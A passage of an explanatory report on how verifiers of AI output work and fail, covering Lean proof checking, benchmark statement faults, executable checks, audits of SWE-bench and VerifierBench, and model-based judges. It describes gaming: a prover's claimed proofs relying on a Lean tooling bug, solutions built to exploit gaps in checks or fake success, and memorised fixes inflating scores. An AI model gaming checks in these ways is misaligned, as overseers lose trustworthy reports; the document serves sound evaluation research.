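The tests also missed some failures. Stenström had assumed that any code the tests never ran was unnecessary, and he told the agent to delete it, which cut one component from 786 lines to 453. He then worried that he had cut too much and had the agent write a fuzzer, whose random pages broke the parser. He had each failure fixed and added to the tests, after which the parser handled 3 million generated pages without crashing. Checking for crashes requires no knowledge of HTML, but it found faults that thousands of expert-written examples had missed.

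### What a proof checker certifies

A machine-checked proof is the strictest oracle available because it covers every case its statement mentions, while tests cover only the inputs that someone runs. In Lean, a person or an AI system writes a formal statement and a derivation of it. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that every step follows from the rules of Lean's logic.

Users have to trust the checker and the statement being proved, but they don't have to trust the prover. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again.

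The reliability of proof checkers became a practical concern in 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers as AI models got very good at finding them. Lean's developers recommend exporting important proofs and running them through several independently written checkers, because these are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a proof checker with a formal proof of its own correctness.

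One observer had not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to, but an earlier case comes close. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in the software around Lean's kernel that made some proofs appear complete although the kernel had never checked them in the ordinary way. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. If false successes earn a reward during training, a model can find such a bug without anyone asking for an exploit.

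The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how a community can check something that nobody could read in full. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the 17-million-line Lean proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. That day, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that independently written kernels accepted the proof. He also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without the axiom check, a proof could assume what it was supposed to establish.

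The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Besides repeating the checks on the proof, they had to make sure it proved the right theorem. They put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the statement in that file.

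### Why someone still has to read the statement

The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof. Experts had already examined the statement carefully, and the prover had no part in wording it.

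Alpöge's release also contains results about Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family, with their own formal statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these statements clause by clause. Two of them require the real part to be greater than 0, which excludes genuine zeros with real part 0. If the condition were "at least 0", both statements would be false.

A mistake that makes a formal statement false tends to get noticed, since a false statement has no valid proof. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because the kernel will accept an easy proof of it. For example, nobody noticed that a formal version of one of Paul Erdős's problems was weaker than he had intended until the AI system Aristotle found a trivial proof of it.

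Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for faulty statements in five sets of Lean problems used to compare AI provers. One linear algebra statement left out the condition that a space is finite-dimensional, which the result needs. Another problem was to prove an inequality and find when its two sides are equal, but the formal version left out the second part. A third problem required that a sequence not match itself after any shift smaller than *N*, including a shift of zero. Every sequence matches itself after a shift of zero, so no sequence could meet the conditions, and a prover could derive anything from them.

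Lean's arithmetic conventions are consistent, but they can make a statement that looks like ordinary mathematics mean something else. Division by zero gives zero, for example, and so does 2 − 3 if the numbers are natural numbers.

The researchers' automated checks produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the five benchmarks, which contain about 10,000 problems in all. Many findings are only warnings and the versions overlap, so this total is not a count of broken problems. The tools supplied machine-checkable evidence of a fault for 398 findings. Half of those came from one benchmark whose files declared axioms, which a prover could cite instead of giving a real proof.

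Faulty problem statements can make scores too low or too high. Two AI provers tested on 20 problems with confirmed faults solved none of them, because the statements were unprovable. After the statements were corrected, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Elsewhere, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

Language models can help screen statements, but someone still has to check what they flag. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 flagged 91% of the real mismatches, but only 24% of its flags were correct.

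### Proving things about software

Proving software correct used to cost too much for almost everyone. The usual example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, or nearly 1.5 million per library (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

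The property is roughly the date parser's crash test, applied to every input below a size limit instead of only the inputs someone tried. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 small programs that developers had written for fuzzing the libraries. Each program must exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

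This makes the comparison with seL4 less direct than it appears from the headline figures. The seL4 proof established that the code meets a detailed specification, which is a much stronger property than not crashing. A date parser that returned 1 January for every input could still be proved not to crash. Even so, memory errors are a major source of security holes, so ruling them out is valuable even without a further specification.

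A proof also covers only what someone chose to prove. When Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, they found that it silently produced wrong code because of bugs in its unproved parts. Combining proof with testing can cover more. According to Lean's website, the cloud provider AWS did this for Cedar, a language for access-control rules. Its engineers proved security properties of a model written in Lean, then used differential testing to compare the production code with the model. The model acts as a trusted second implementation, though the comparison covers only the inputs they run.

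### Reports and contracts

Most documents have no reference implementation or formal statement, but parts of them can be checked against definite answers. Suppose a model writes a business report containing this sentence: "Sales rose by 12.5%, from £4.0 million to £4.5 million, because of the new prices." A program can confirm the percentage, and it can look up both sales figures if the company's accounts are available in a structured form. Checking the claim about the cause requires evidence about what customers would have done at the old prices, which can't be calculated from these figures.

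A program can easily check whether the exact words of a quotation appear in the source, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation, but this check can miss a change in meaning. If a report quotes the chief executive as saying "our best year", the quotation will pass even if the source reads "this was not our best year". Someone who reads the full sentence in the source will notice at once that the quotation reverses its meaning.

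A program can look up a citation in a database to check that the cited work exists and that its title, authors and year match, although a missing entry may mean only that the database is incomplete. A real paper cited for a finding it doesn't contain will pass this lookup, because whether the work supports the claim depends on what both of them mean.

Contracts have more structure for a program to use. A program can calculate that a payment due 30 days after 15 January falls on 14 February, check that every clause the contract refers to exists, and find capitalised terms that the contract never defines. Kaner calls checks for impossible values *constraint oracles*. His example is an American ZIP code, which must have five or nine digits. A six-digit code is certainly wrong, but a five-digit code may also be wrong because it belongs to another town.

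A program can check for a missing clause only if someone has specified which clauses the contract needs. A lawyer could require every supply contract to name the governing law and limit liability. That rule would turn part of the lawyer's judgment into a specified oracle. The program still couldn't check whether a liability limit of £50,000 is acceptable for this customer, or whether "reasonable efforts" requires enough of the supplier.

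Comparing a document with a model answer is unreliable because there are many good ways to write the same thing. Even short answers are hard to match. Studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed found that rule-based checkers wrongly rejected 7 to 14% of correct answers in mathematics, on average, and 42 to 65% in general science. Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently. A contract clause has far more acceptable wordings than a number does, and a small change such as "may" for "must" can reverse its effect. Judging a clause takes a reader who understands the deal, or a language model given written criteria (a *rubric*).

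## How executable checks are written and tested

An executable check is a verifier that checks an output by running code, such as a test suite or a program that adds up invoices. Writing one that catches an obvious mistake is fairly easy, but it is harder to write one that also accepts every correct output, including forms its author never thought of.

### Building a check step by step

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's meeting rooms, and an employee asks it to book a room for six people for an hour on Tuesday morning. Whoever writes the check lists what the request requires and, separately, what it leaves open. The agent may choose any free room that is big enough, any start time that lets the meeting end by noon, and any title. It may also consult the calendar before booking. No check should depend on these choices.

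The author then writes one check per requirement, so that a failure shows which requirement the agent missed.

| Requirement | Check | Wrong output it should reject |
|---|---|---|
| The agent books a room | The calendar has exactly one new booking | The agent reports success but books nothing |
| The meeting is on Tuesday | The booking has Tuesday's date | A booking a week late |
| It lasts an hour and ends by noon | Length is 60 minutes, end is 12:00 or earlier | 11:30 to 12:30 |
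| Six people fit | The room has at least six seats | A four-seat room |
| Other meetings stay as they were | All earlier bookings are unchanged | The agent moves another team's meeting to free a room |

All five checks read the calendar and ignore the agent's final message, because an agent can report a booking it never made.

Next, the author collects outputs whose right verdict is known and runs the checks on all of them. The correct outputs should differ in as many permitted ways as possible. They might include a 9:00 booking in a ten-seat room, an 11:00 booking in a six-seat room, and a booking by an agent that first looked up which rooms have a projector. The wrong ones should include unfinished work, near misses, side effects and attempts to fool the check. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) applies this idea to software tests. For each task, it evaluates a test suite on a pool of correct patches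 (sets of changes to a program's code) and a pool of incorrect ones.

Even a varied collection of examples can miss a mistake in the check. In *mutation testing*, the author looks for such gaps by planting small faults in the check. Changing "at least six seats" to "more than six seats" makes the check wrongly reject a six-seat room, but the author will notice only if the collection includes a booking for one. When a fault goes unnoticed, the author can add an example that exposes it. Some changes, though, have no effect, such as replacing "at least six" with "more than five", because seats come in whole numbers. The technique goes back at least to a 1978 paper by Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward on choosing test data for ordinary programs.

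The author should also run the checks several times on the same output, starting from the same calendar. A check that works out "Tuesday" from today's date will give a different verdict on a stored output next week. The author then gives the check a version number and records it with every verdict, so that if someone later fixes a bug in the check, the company will know which verdicts to redo.

### Auditing the checks in existing benchmarks

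Published benchmarks often contain faulty checks. For *VerifierBench*, released in October 2026, researchers took 267 tasks from seven benchmarks for AI agents, each with its own verifier. They wrote correct and wrong solutions to every task and audited the verifiers in six ways:

- **Replay:** the verifier's verdict on every solution must match the label the researchers gave it.
- **Repeatability:** running the verifier again from the same starting state must give the same verdict.
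- **Provenance:** each recorded verdict must be traceable to the exact solution and verifier version.
- **Consistent labels:** two solutions that look identical to the verifier can't have opposite labels.
- **Trivial verifiers:** the solutions must expose a program that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution.
- **Mutation testing:** if someone alters one check in the verifier, the verdict on at least one solution must change.

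The researchers excluded 45 tasks because of defects in the original verifiers. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In 35 of them, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In another, the verifier was supposed to check that a web page triggered no alert, but it passed pages when the browser failed to start. The verifiers for three tasks from SWE-bench Verified misread test reports and gave full credit for an empty report, so a patch that did nothing could pass.

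One bug accounts for 35 of the 45 exclusions, so the overall exclusion rate of 17% is a poor estimate of how often verifiers are defective. Outside Terminal-Bench, the researchers excluded 8 of 230 tasks. The other 222 tasks passed all six audits, and their solutions exposed all 1,410 planted faults. These results don't prove that every label is right, because a label and a verifier can contain the same mistake.

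### When AI agents write the checks

The researchers then asked 19 language models to write a new verifier for each of the 222 tasks. Each model received the same instruction and environment as an agent solving the task and had up to 90 minutes. It could not see the 4,993 solutions that the researchers later used to test the verifiers. Of these, 1,566 were correct, including 840 with cosmetic changes and 504 that reached the goal by another route. The 3,427 wrong solutions included 798 attacks, which exploited gaps in the checks or faked signs of success.

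A model's score is the Youden index of its verifiers times 100, averaged over tasks, with crashes and missing verdicts counted as errors. Scores ranged from 10.6 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini to 62.1 for GPT-6 Astra. The models' verifiers rejected 79 to 96% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 21 to 70% of the correct ones.

The imbalance depends heavily on the kind of task. These are averages over the 19 models:

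| What the verifier inspects | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The functions an agent called, with their inputs | 79% | 86% | 0.65 |
| The state the agent left behind, such as a shop's order records | 28% | 85% | 0.13 |
| A patch to a software project | 40% | 91% | 0.31 |

Resistance to attacks is a poor sign of quality on its own. On tasks that leave a changed state behind, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers accepted none of the attacks but only 23% of the correct solutions.

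The verifiers that reject everything account for most of the false rejections. In one batch of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers, 123 accepted every correct solution to their task, 76 accepted none, and 23 fell in between. Of the 76, 75 also rejected every wrong solution. The published rates imply that the other 147 verifiers in the batch accepted about 97% of correct solutions and rejected about 92% of wrong ones, for a Youden index of 0.89, compared with 0.59 for the whole batch. Running each verifier on one solution known to be correct would have caught all 75. Someone would still have to write working checks for those tasks, which may be harder than the rest.

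### Why the agents' own tests missed the errors

The agents could test their verifiers on solutions they wrote themselves, and many did. In one banking task, an agent had to submit a customer's credit-card application and record why an account was closed. GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier that used a list of permitted operations to catch unrelated changes to the customer's records. The task also allowed a query that only reads the customer's history of disputed charges, but the list left it out. All nine correct solutions in the hidden set used this query, and the verifier rejected each one as an "unrelated or unsupported mutation".

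The agent's own example of a correct solution did not include the query, so it could not have exposed the gap. The example also never passed, because the agent had used up the 20 code runs it was allowed in the bank's simulated system. The agent acknowledged that its testing was incomplete and submitted the verifier anyway.

In other cases, the self-tests passed but missed the error. For a task to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, one verifier rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`, presumably to stop solvers from tampering with the test setup. When the agent tested the verifier, it accepted a correct patch to a different file and rejected wrong patches. But in Django, `__init__.py` files can contain ordinary code, and all four correct patches in the hidden set changed one, so the verifier rejected them all. Another verifier by the same model protected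 only the tests. It accepted all four correct patches and rejected the same ten wrong ones.

The researchers traced 16 such verifiers in detail. Eight had passed self-tests that used only solutions the faulty check already allowed, and for the other eight no correct solution had ever passed. They chose these cases to explain failures, so the even split is not an estimate of how common each kind is. Adding more wrong examples would not have helped, because a wrong patch can fail both an unjustified check and a justified one. The researchers recommend tracing every check back to a stated requirement and testing it on solutions that vary something the task permits, but they have not measured how well this works.

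A higher reasoning setting did not help GPT-6 Astra either, changing its score by about one point or less. But the model used up its 20 runs far more often, on 77 of 127 tasks instead of 4 in one setup. In 30 of 32 cases on the banking and retail tasks in that setup, it ran out before writing a first version of the verifier, which left no runs for testing.

### Refining small checks from their own errors

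The agents in VerifierBench had no labelled outputs to learn from, but Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) started with a set of them in *AutoPyVerifier*. They took GPT-4.1's answers to four benchmarks, labelled each as correct or wrong with the benchmark's own evaluator, and had a language model write checks to reproduce the labels.

The model first proposes up to three sets of small Python functions. Each function tests one property, such as whether an answer states two different final results. A program runs the sets on the labelled outputs. The model then looks at up to ten outputs that a set wrongly accepted and ten that it wrongly rejected, and it describes the loopholes and needless restrictions behind them. In a second call, it writes up to three revised sets. The cycle repeats 20 times, each time starting from the set with the highest value of

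F1 + *α* × exploration − *β* × number of functions + *γ* × feasibility

F1 combines precision and recall into one score. The exploration term gives higher scores to sets that the search has rarely revised. Feasibility is 1 if a set accepts more than half of the correct outputs and rejects more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. This steers the search away from checks that reject everything. The final sets contain one to six functions.

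Here are the F1 scores with GPT-5.4 writing the checks. The last column applies the same checks, unchanged, to another model's answers.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1's answers, first set → refined set | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers, first set → refined set |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 38.8 → 80.1 | 50.1 → 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 → 79.6 | 43.9 → 78.7 |
| ComplexFuncBench (calling functions) | 30.1 → 85.1 | 49.7 → 49.7 |
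| IFBench (following instructions) | 28.5 → 42.6 | 25.1 → 37.1 |

The scores on GPT-4.1's answers are optimistic, because the search used the same answers to improve the checks and the researchers reported the best of 27 settings. The scores in the other column are a fairer test, although the problems are the same. Most of the improvement carried over, but it disappeared on function calling.

Some of the first sets of checks probably rejected correct answers, which was the main fault in VerifierBench. GPT-4.1 solved 36.7% of the AIME problems, so a program that rejected every answer would score 38.8 if F1 is averaged over the two verdicts. Three of the five models that wrote checks started at exactly that score.

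Several of the refined checks look for signs of trouble instead of testing requirements. One function for programming problems searches the submitted code for words such as "maybe" and "probably". GPT-4.1 tends to write these words when it is stuck, but the function doesn't test whether the program works. The best set of checks for AIME compares the answer with a reference answer, so it is of little use on new problems that lack one. When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka let GPT-4.1 call the refined checks while it worked, its accuracy rose by 17 points on IFBench and by 2 to 7 points on the other benchmarks.

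### Answer checkers that reject correct answers

People also write checks that are too strict. Rule-based checkers for maths answers mostly make this error, as the rates in the previous section show. Gupta and Joshi report one that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a standard set of maths problems and accepted no wrong ones. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct and had been rejected mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it was supposed to handle.

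Checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. One accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more. It probably allowed an error proportional to the size of the answer, which is sensible for a measurement but wrong for a count.

### Test suites that accept wrong programs

Test suites for code, by contrast, tend to err by accepting incorrect programs. HumanEval, published by OpenAI, was for years the usual benchmark for AI-written code. According to *DolphCoder* (2024), it has 164 programming problems with an average of 9.6 tests each, while MBPP, a similar benchmark of 500 problems, has three tests each.

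*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) extended HumanEval's tests about 80-fold. A language model wrote some of the new inputs, and a program produced many more by altering existing ones. The extended tests lowered models' scores by up to 19–29%, depending on how many attempts each model had. A reduced version with one forty-seventh as many tests, roughly 16 per problem, was about as effective, so choosing good inputs mattered much more than having many.

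The same project extended MBPP's tests 35-fold. Gupta and Joshi cite a later study in which 15.3% of a model's programs passed the original MBPP tests but failed the extended ones. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong. The rest solved the problem as stated, but the extended tests rejected them for other reasons.

### SWE-bench Verified: wrong patches that pass

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from a bug or feature request that a developer resolved in real software. An AI-written patch is accepted if it passes the developer's tests. Researchers have repeatedly added tests to see how many of the accepted patches are wrong.

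Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found that SWE-bench ran only the test files that the developer had edited for each fix. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the previously passing patches failed.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model write tests on which the AI's patch and the developer's patch behave differently. In one task, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when users switched off automatic evaluation. The AI's patch stopped these errors by skipping the check in that mode, so the library would also accept points that did have imaginary coordinates. No existing test included such a point, but the new one did. Of all passing patches, 29.6% behaved differently from the developer's. The researchers inspected 77 of these and judged 29% certainly wrong, which suggests that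 about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used mutation testing on the benchmark. They generated plausible but wrong patches for each task and added tests that reject them, along with tests for code that the original suite never ran. The studies give a range of estimates:

| Study | How it looked for wrong patches | Share of passing patches it rejected |
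|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (March 2025) | All of the project's tests | 7.8% |
| *UTBoost* (2025) | Extra tests written by a language model | 15.7% |
| Yu and colleagues (March 2026) | Mutation testing and tests of unexercised code | 19.8% |
| *SWE-Proof* (2026) | New tests that separate a patch from the developer's | 26.8% |

The studies examined different AI systems with tests of different strength, so these figures don't show that the problem is growing. The last figure probably overestimates how many patches are wrong. It counts any difference from the developer's patch that a test can detect, and in Wang and colleagues' sample most such differences were not clearly errors.

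The percentages are also shares of accepted patches, not of wrong patches, so they are not false acceptance rates. Yu and colleagues' results allow a rough calculation of that rate for the leading system, whose score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% under stronger tests. If the stronger tests are right, 37.8% of the system's patches were wrong, and the original tests accepted 44% of those wrong patches (16.6 of the 37.8 points). Such errors can distort comparisons between systems, since the leader dropped to fifth place under the stronger tests.

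Wrong patches pass even more often when they are written to deceive the tests. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an attacker allowed several attempts succeeded on 28.5% of the tasks sampled, finding a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

### SWE-bench Verified: correct patches that fail

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to filter out tasks whose tests reject correct patches. Engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. *RoboBugBench* (2026) notes that the reviewers flagged 61.1% of the original tasks for unfair tests but did not look for tests that accept wrong patches. It argues that benchmarks should publish both error rates or neither.

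Many unfair tests survived the review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests required features beyond those described. One task described a single bug in SymPy, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three bugs.

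About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty, and the best model at the time left only 19% of tasks unsolved. As models improve, faulty tests will cause a growing share of their remaining failures, which is the base-rate effect again. Passes can also be suspect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone, and in one case it recalled in its reasoning the release notes that named a required parameter. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some original fixes or task descriptions from memory.

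OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation later that year after auditing SWE-Bench Pro. Other researchers have since repaired SWE-Bench Pro in a revised version that, according to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), changes 102 of the 731 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. Researchers still use SWE-bench Verified as research material, including in VerifierBench, but a high score on it is now weak evidence of skill at repairing software.

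### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

Maintainers' decisions are another standard for judging a test suite. In METR's study, maintainers rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests, a larger share than any of the added tests rejected, partly because maintainers also judged style. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR also asked them to rate how close each patch was to being mergeable, and counting every rating above 80% as a pass gave much the same result.

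METR also looked for false rejections by showing maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests. The maintainers found a valid patch for only 1 of 27 issues. This is compatible with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. METR's sample was also small and came from three projects.

Merge decisions in everyday work are harder to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 patches that AI agents submitted to real projects and concluded that the outcome alone is not enough to measure an agent's performance. Some rejections came from how a project organised its work, and others had no recorded reason. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of AI agents' rejected patches reflected clear failures by the agent. METR avoided much of this problem by asking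 maintainers for a reason each time.

### What decides the direction of the errors

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that whether a verifier's errors are mostly false acceptances or false rejections depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a set of rules, a test suite or a language model. In the cases here, checks falsely reject outputs when they test too much and falsely accept them when they test too little.

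A check built around a single known solution can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. In SWE-bench, the developer who fixed a bug also wrote the tests for that fix. Those tests use the function names the developer chose, so they reject correct patches that use different names. They also try only the inputs the developer considered, so they accept some wrong patches. An answer key that lists one form of each answer mostly produces false rejections, because a wrong answer rarely matches it. Three tests of a short program mostly produce false acceptances, because they don't restrict how the program is written and reveal little about what it does on other inputs.

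An agent told to write tests that block cheating adds restrictions, and each one may exclude correct solutions. In one study of AI-written tests meant to close gaps in existing suites, 61.9% were defective and rejected even the reference patch. A stronger test suite therefore tends to accept fewer wrong outputs but reject more correct ones, unless someone also runs it on a variety of correct outputs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests for all 500 tasks before using them and found that 53 tasks had tests tied to details of the developer's own patch. They revised or removed those tests before publishing their results.

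## Language models as checkers

A *model-based verifier* is a language model that reads an output and returns a verdict. Companies and researchers use it for questions that a program can't answer, such as whether a contract clause says what the parties agreed, rather than whether the contract's dates are consistent. It can recognise a correct answer in wording that nobody anticipated, which many executable checks can't do. However, its verdict is a prediction, and it can accept a wrong answer that is persuasive.

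### From a single prompt to an agent

Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant to answer emails. A customer asks whether she can return a lamp she bought five weeks ago, and the assistant replies, "Yes, you have 60 days." In fact, the shop allows 30 days, or a year if the lamp is faulty.

The simplest verifier is a *prompted judge*. The shop gives a language model the email and the reply and asks whether the reply is correct. This takes minutes to set up and needs no labelled examples. But the judge doesn't have the shop's rules, and 60 days is a common return period, so it may well accept the reply.

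Some judges also receive a *reference answer*, which is a reply that the staff know to be right. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes such a judge as a function of the question, the reference and the candidate answer. An ideal judge bases its verdict on the reference, even when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. The judge only has to compare two replies and find contradictions, such as "60 days" in one and "30 days" in the other. But each reference covers just one question, and the staff can't write one for every email before the assistant answers it.

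A *rubric* is a set of criteria that can apply to many outputs. The shop's rubric might require a reply about returns to state the 30-day limit, mention the longer period for faulty goods, and avoid promising a refund before someone has inspected the item. The judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, so the staff can see which ones a reply failed, and a program can combine the verdicts by a fixed rule.

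A judge model can be more reliable when a fixed rule sets the score. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared rules for choosing among a model's answers, with human grades as the standard. When the judge scored answers on a five-point scale, its errors worked against the human preference in 29 of 48 comparisons with DeepSeek as the judge and 21 with MiniMax M3.1 Flash. When the judge only named the type of error and a fixed table converted that type into a score, the number fell to 4 for each model.

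A model given a rubric must still decide how strictly to apply each criterion. A *trained verifier* learns this from outputs that people have already judged. The shop could train a model to recognise which omissions matter, using a few thousand past replies and the staff's verdicts on them. If the shop's policy changed, it would need new verdicts.

All of these verifiers depend on the text they receive. If the customer misremembered and actually bought the lamp 26 days ago, only a verifier that can look up the order will discover that she can still return it. An *agent* has tools for such checks. When it reviews code, it can read the rest of the repository (the project's full set of files), run the program and try inputs that seem likely to fail. This makes it partly an executable check, in which the model chooses what to run and interprets the result. Using tools makes each review slower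 and more expensive.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of this kind that OpenAI trained to review code. It comments on *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that developers review before merging them into a project. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, as well as all of OpenAI's own.

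OpenAI put flag precision before flag recall, accepting that the reviewer would miss some more bugs so that more of its comments would be right. The reason is that developers stop using a tool that is slow or raises too many false alarms, and a reviewer that nobody uses catches nothing. The team wanted each comment to be worth the time it takes to read, which they express with this formula:

value of showing a finding = P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

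- P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right, and P(incorrect) is one minus that.
- C_saved is the cost that the developer avoids by fixing a real problem now.
- C_verification is the cost of checking the finding, which the developer pays whether or not it is right.
- C_false alarm is the further damage from a wrong finding, such as a needless change to working code.

Suppose checking a finding takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15. The following table applies the formula to four invented findings, in minutes.

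| Finding | Chance it is right | Saved if right | Value of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable bug | 80% | 60 | 48 − 10 − 3 = 35 |
| Doubtful bug | 20% | 60 | 12 − 10 − 12 = −10 |
| Doubtful security hole | 20% | 1,000 | 200 − 10 − 12 = 178 |
| Certain typo in a comment | 100% | 5 | 5 − 10 − 0 = −5 |

With these figures, a bug that would waste an hour is worth reporting only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being real. For the security hole, a 2.5% chance is enough. The typo isn't worth reporting at all, and Trębacz and colleagues likewise say the reviewer might ignore a typo in a personal research notebook. The right balance between precision and recall therefore depends on the project. Developers can adjust it with written instructions, which can range from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to reporting as many as possible.

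Earlier automated reviewers usually received only the lines that a pull request changed, perhaps with a little surrounding code. This is fast, but a change that looks correct on its own can break a function in another file. OpenAI had people evaluate reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5 found many serious problems from the changed lines alone but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review further reduced the share of incorrect and unimportant comments.

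Even the human evaluation had errors. Trębacz (2025), in a talk of the same title, says that experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Several times she dismissed a comment on her own code as wrong, then found after an hour's work that the reviewer was right. OpenAI therefore also measures how developers respond to the comments in everyday use.

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. The figures can't establish this, because a developer may follow a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one, and people may respond differently to comments on code they didn't write. The figures also can't be used to estimate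 flag recall, because nobody knows how many of the 64% of Codex's pull requests without comments contained bugs.

#### The token-budget test

The team also tested whether reviewing code takes less computation than writing it. It might, because showing that a change is wrong may only require one good guess about where it fails, whereas writing a correct change can require a broad search. They collected problems that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed, then gave the new reviewer different budgets of *tokens*, the units of text that a model processes. The reviewer found a large share of the known serious problems using a small fraction of the tokens that had been spent on writing the code. A larger budget mainly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate.

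When the budget shrank, recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code, possibly because the mistakes left in AI-written code are harder to find. This matters because the reviewer increasingly has to check AI-written code.

The test set contains only problems that someone had already identified. If a larger budget lets the reviewer find a new bug, that bug can't count toward its score without further human checking. The problems also came from an earlier model's comments, so the set probably contains few bugs that such models tend to miss. The measured recall may therefore be higher than the recall on all bugs.

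#### A separate grader for training

OpenAI uses different verifiers for reviewing developers' code and for training the models that write it. False alarms during training don't waste developers' time, so the training verifier is designed to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms. It can also use extra information about the task, such as exactly what the instructions required. The verifier that reviews developers' code often has to infer what they wanted from incomplete descriptions and changing conventions, and developers stop using it if it infers wrongly.

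Using one verifier both to train a code generator and to review code could make it worse at each job. A generator trained with an oversensitive grader might learn to write overcautious or oddly styled code, which would annoy the people who work with it. Separating the two verifiers has limits, though, because the shipped reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model with different tasks.

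### Error rates with and without a reference

Judges that are given the correct answer make relatively few mistakes. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 by giving it a table, a model's response and the correct answer, and asking whether the response had misread the table. The judge had to ignore other mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic on correctly copied numbers. Three annotators with PhD-level training checked 100 of its judgments and agreed with 92.67% of them on average. Sonnet 3.7 dates from early 2025, so a current model might do better.

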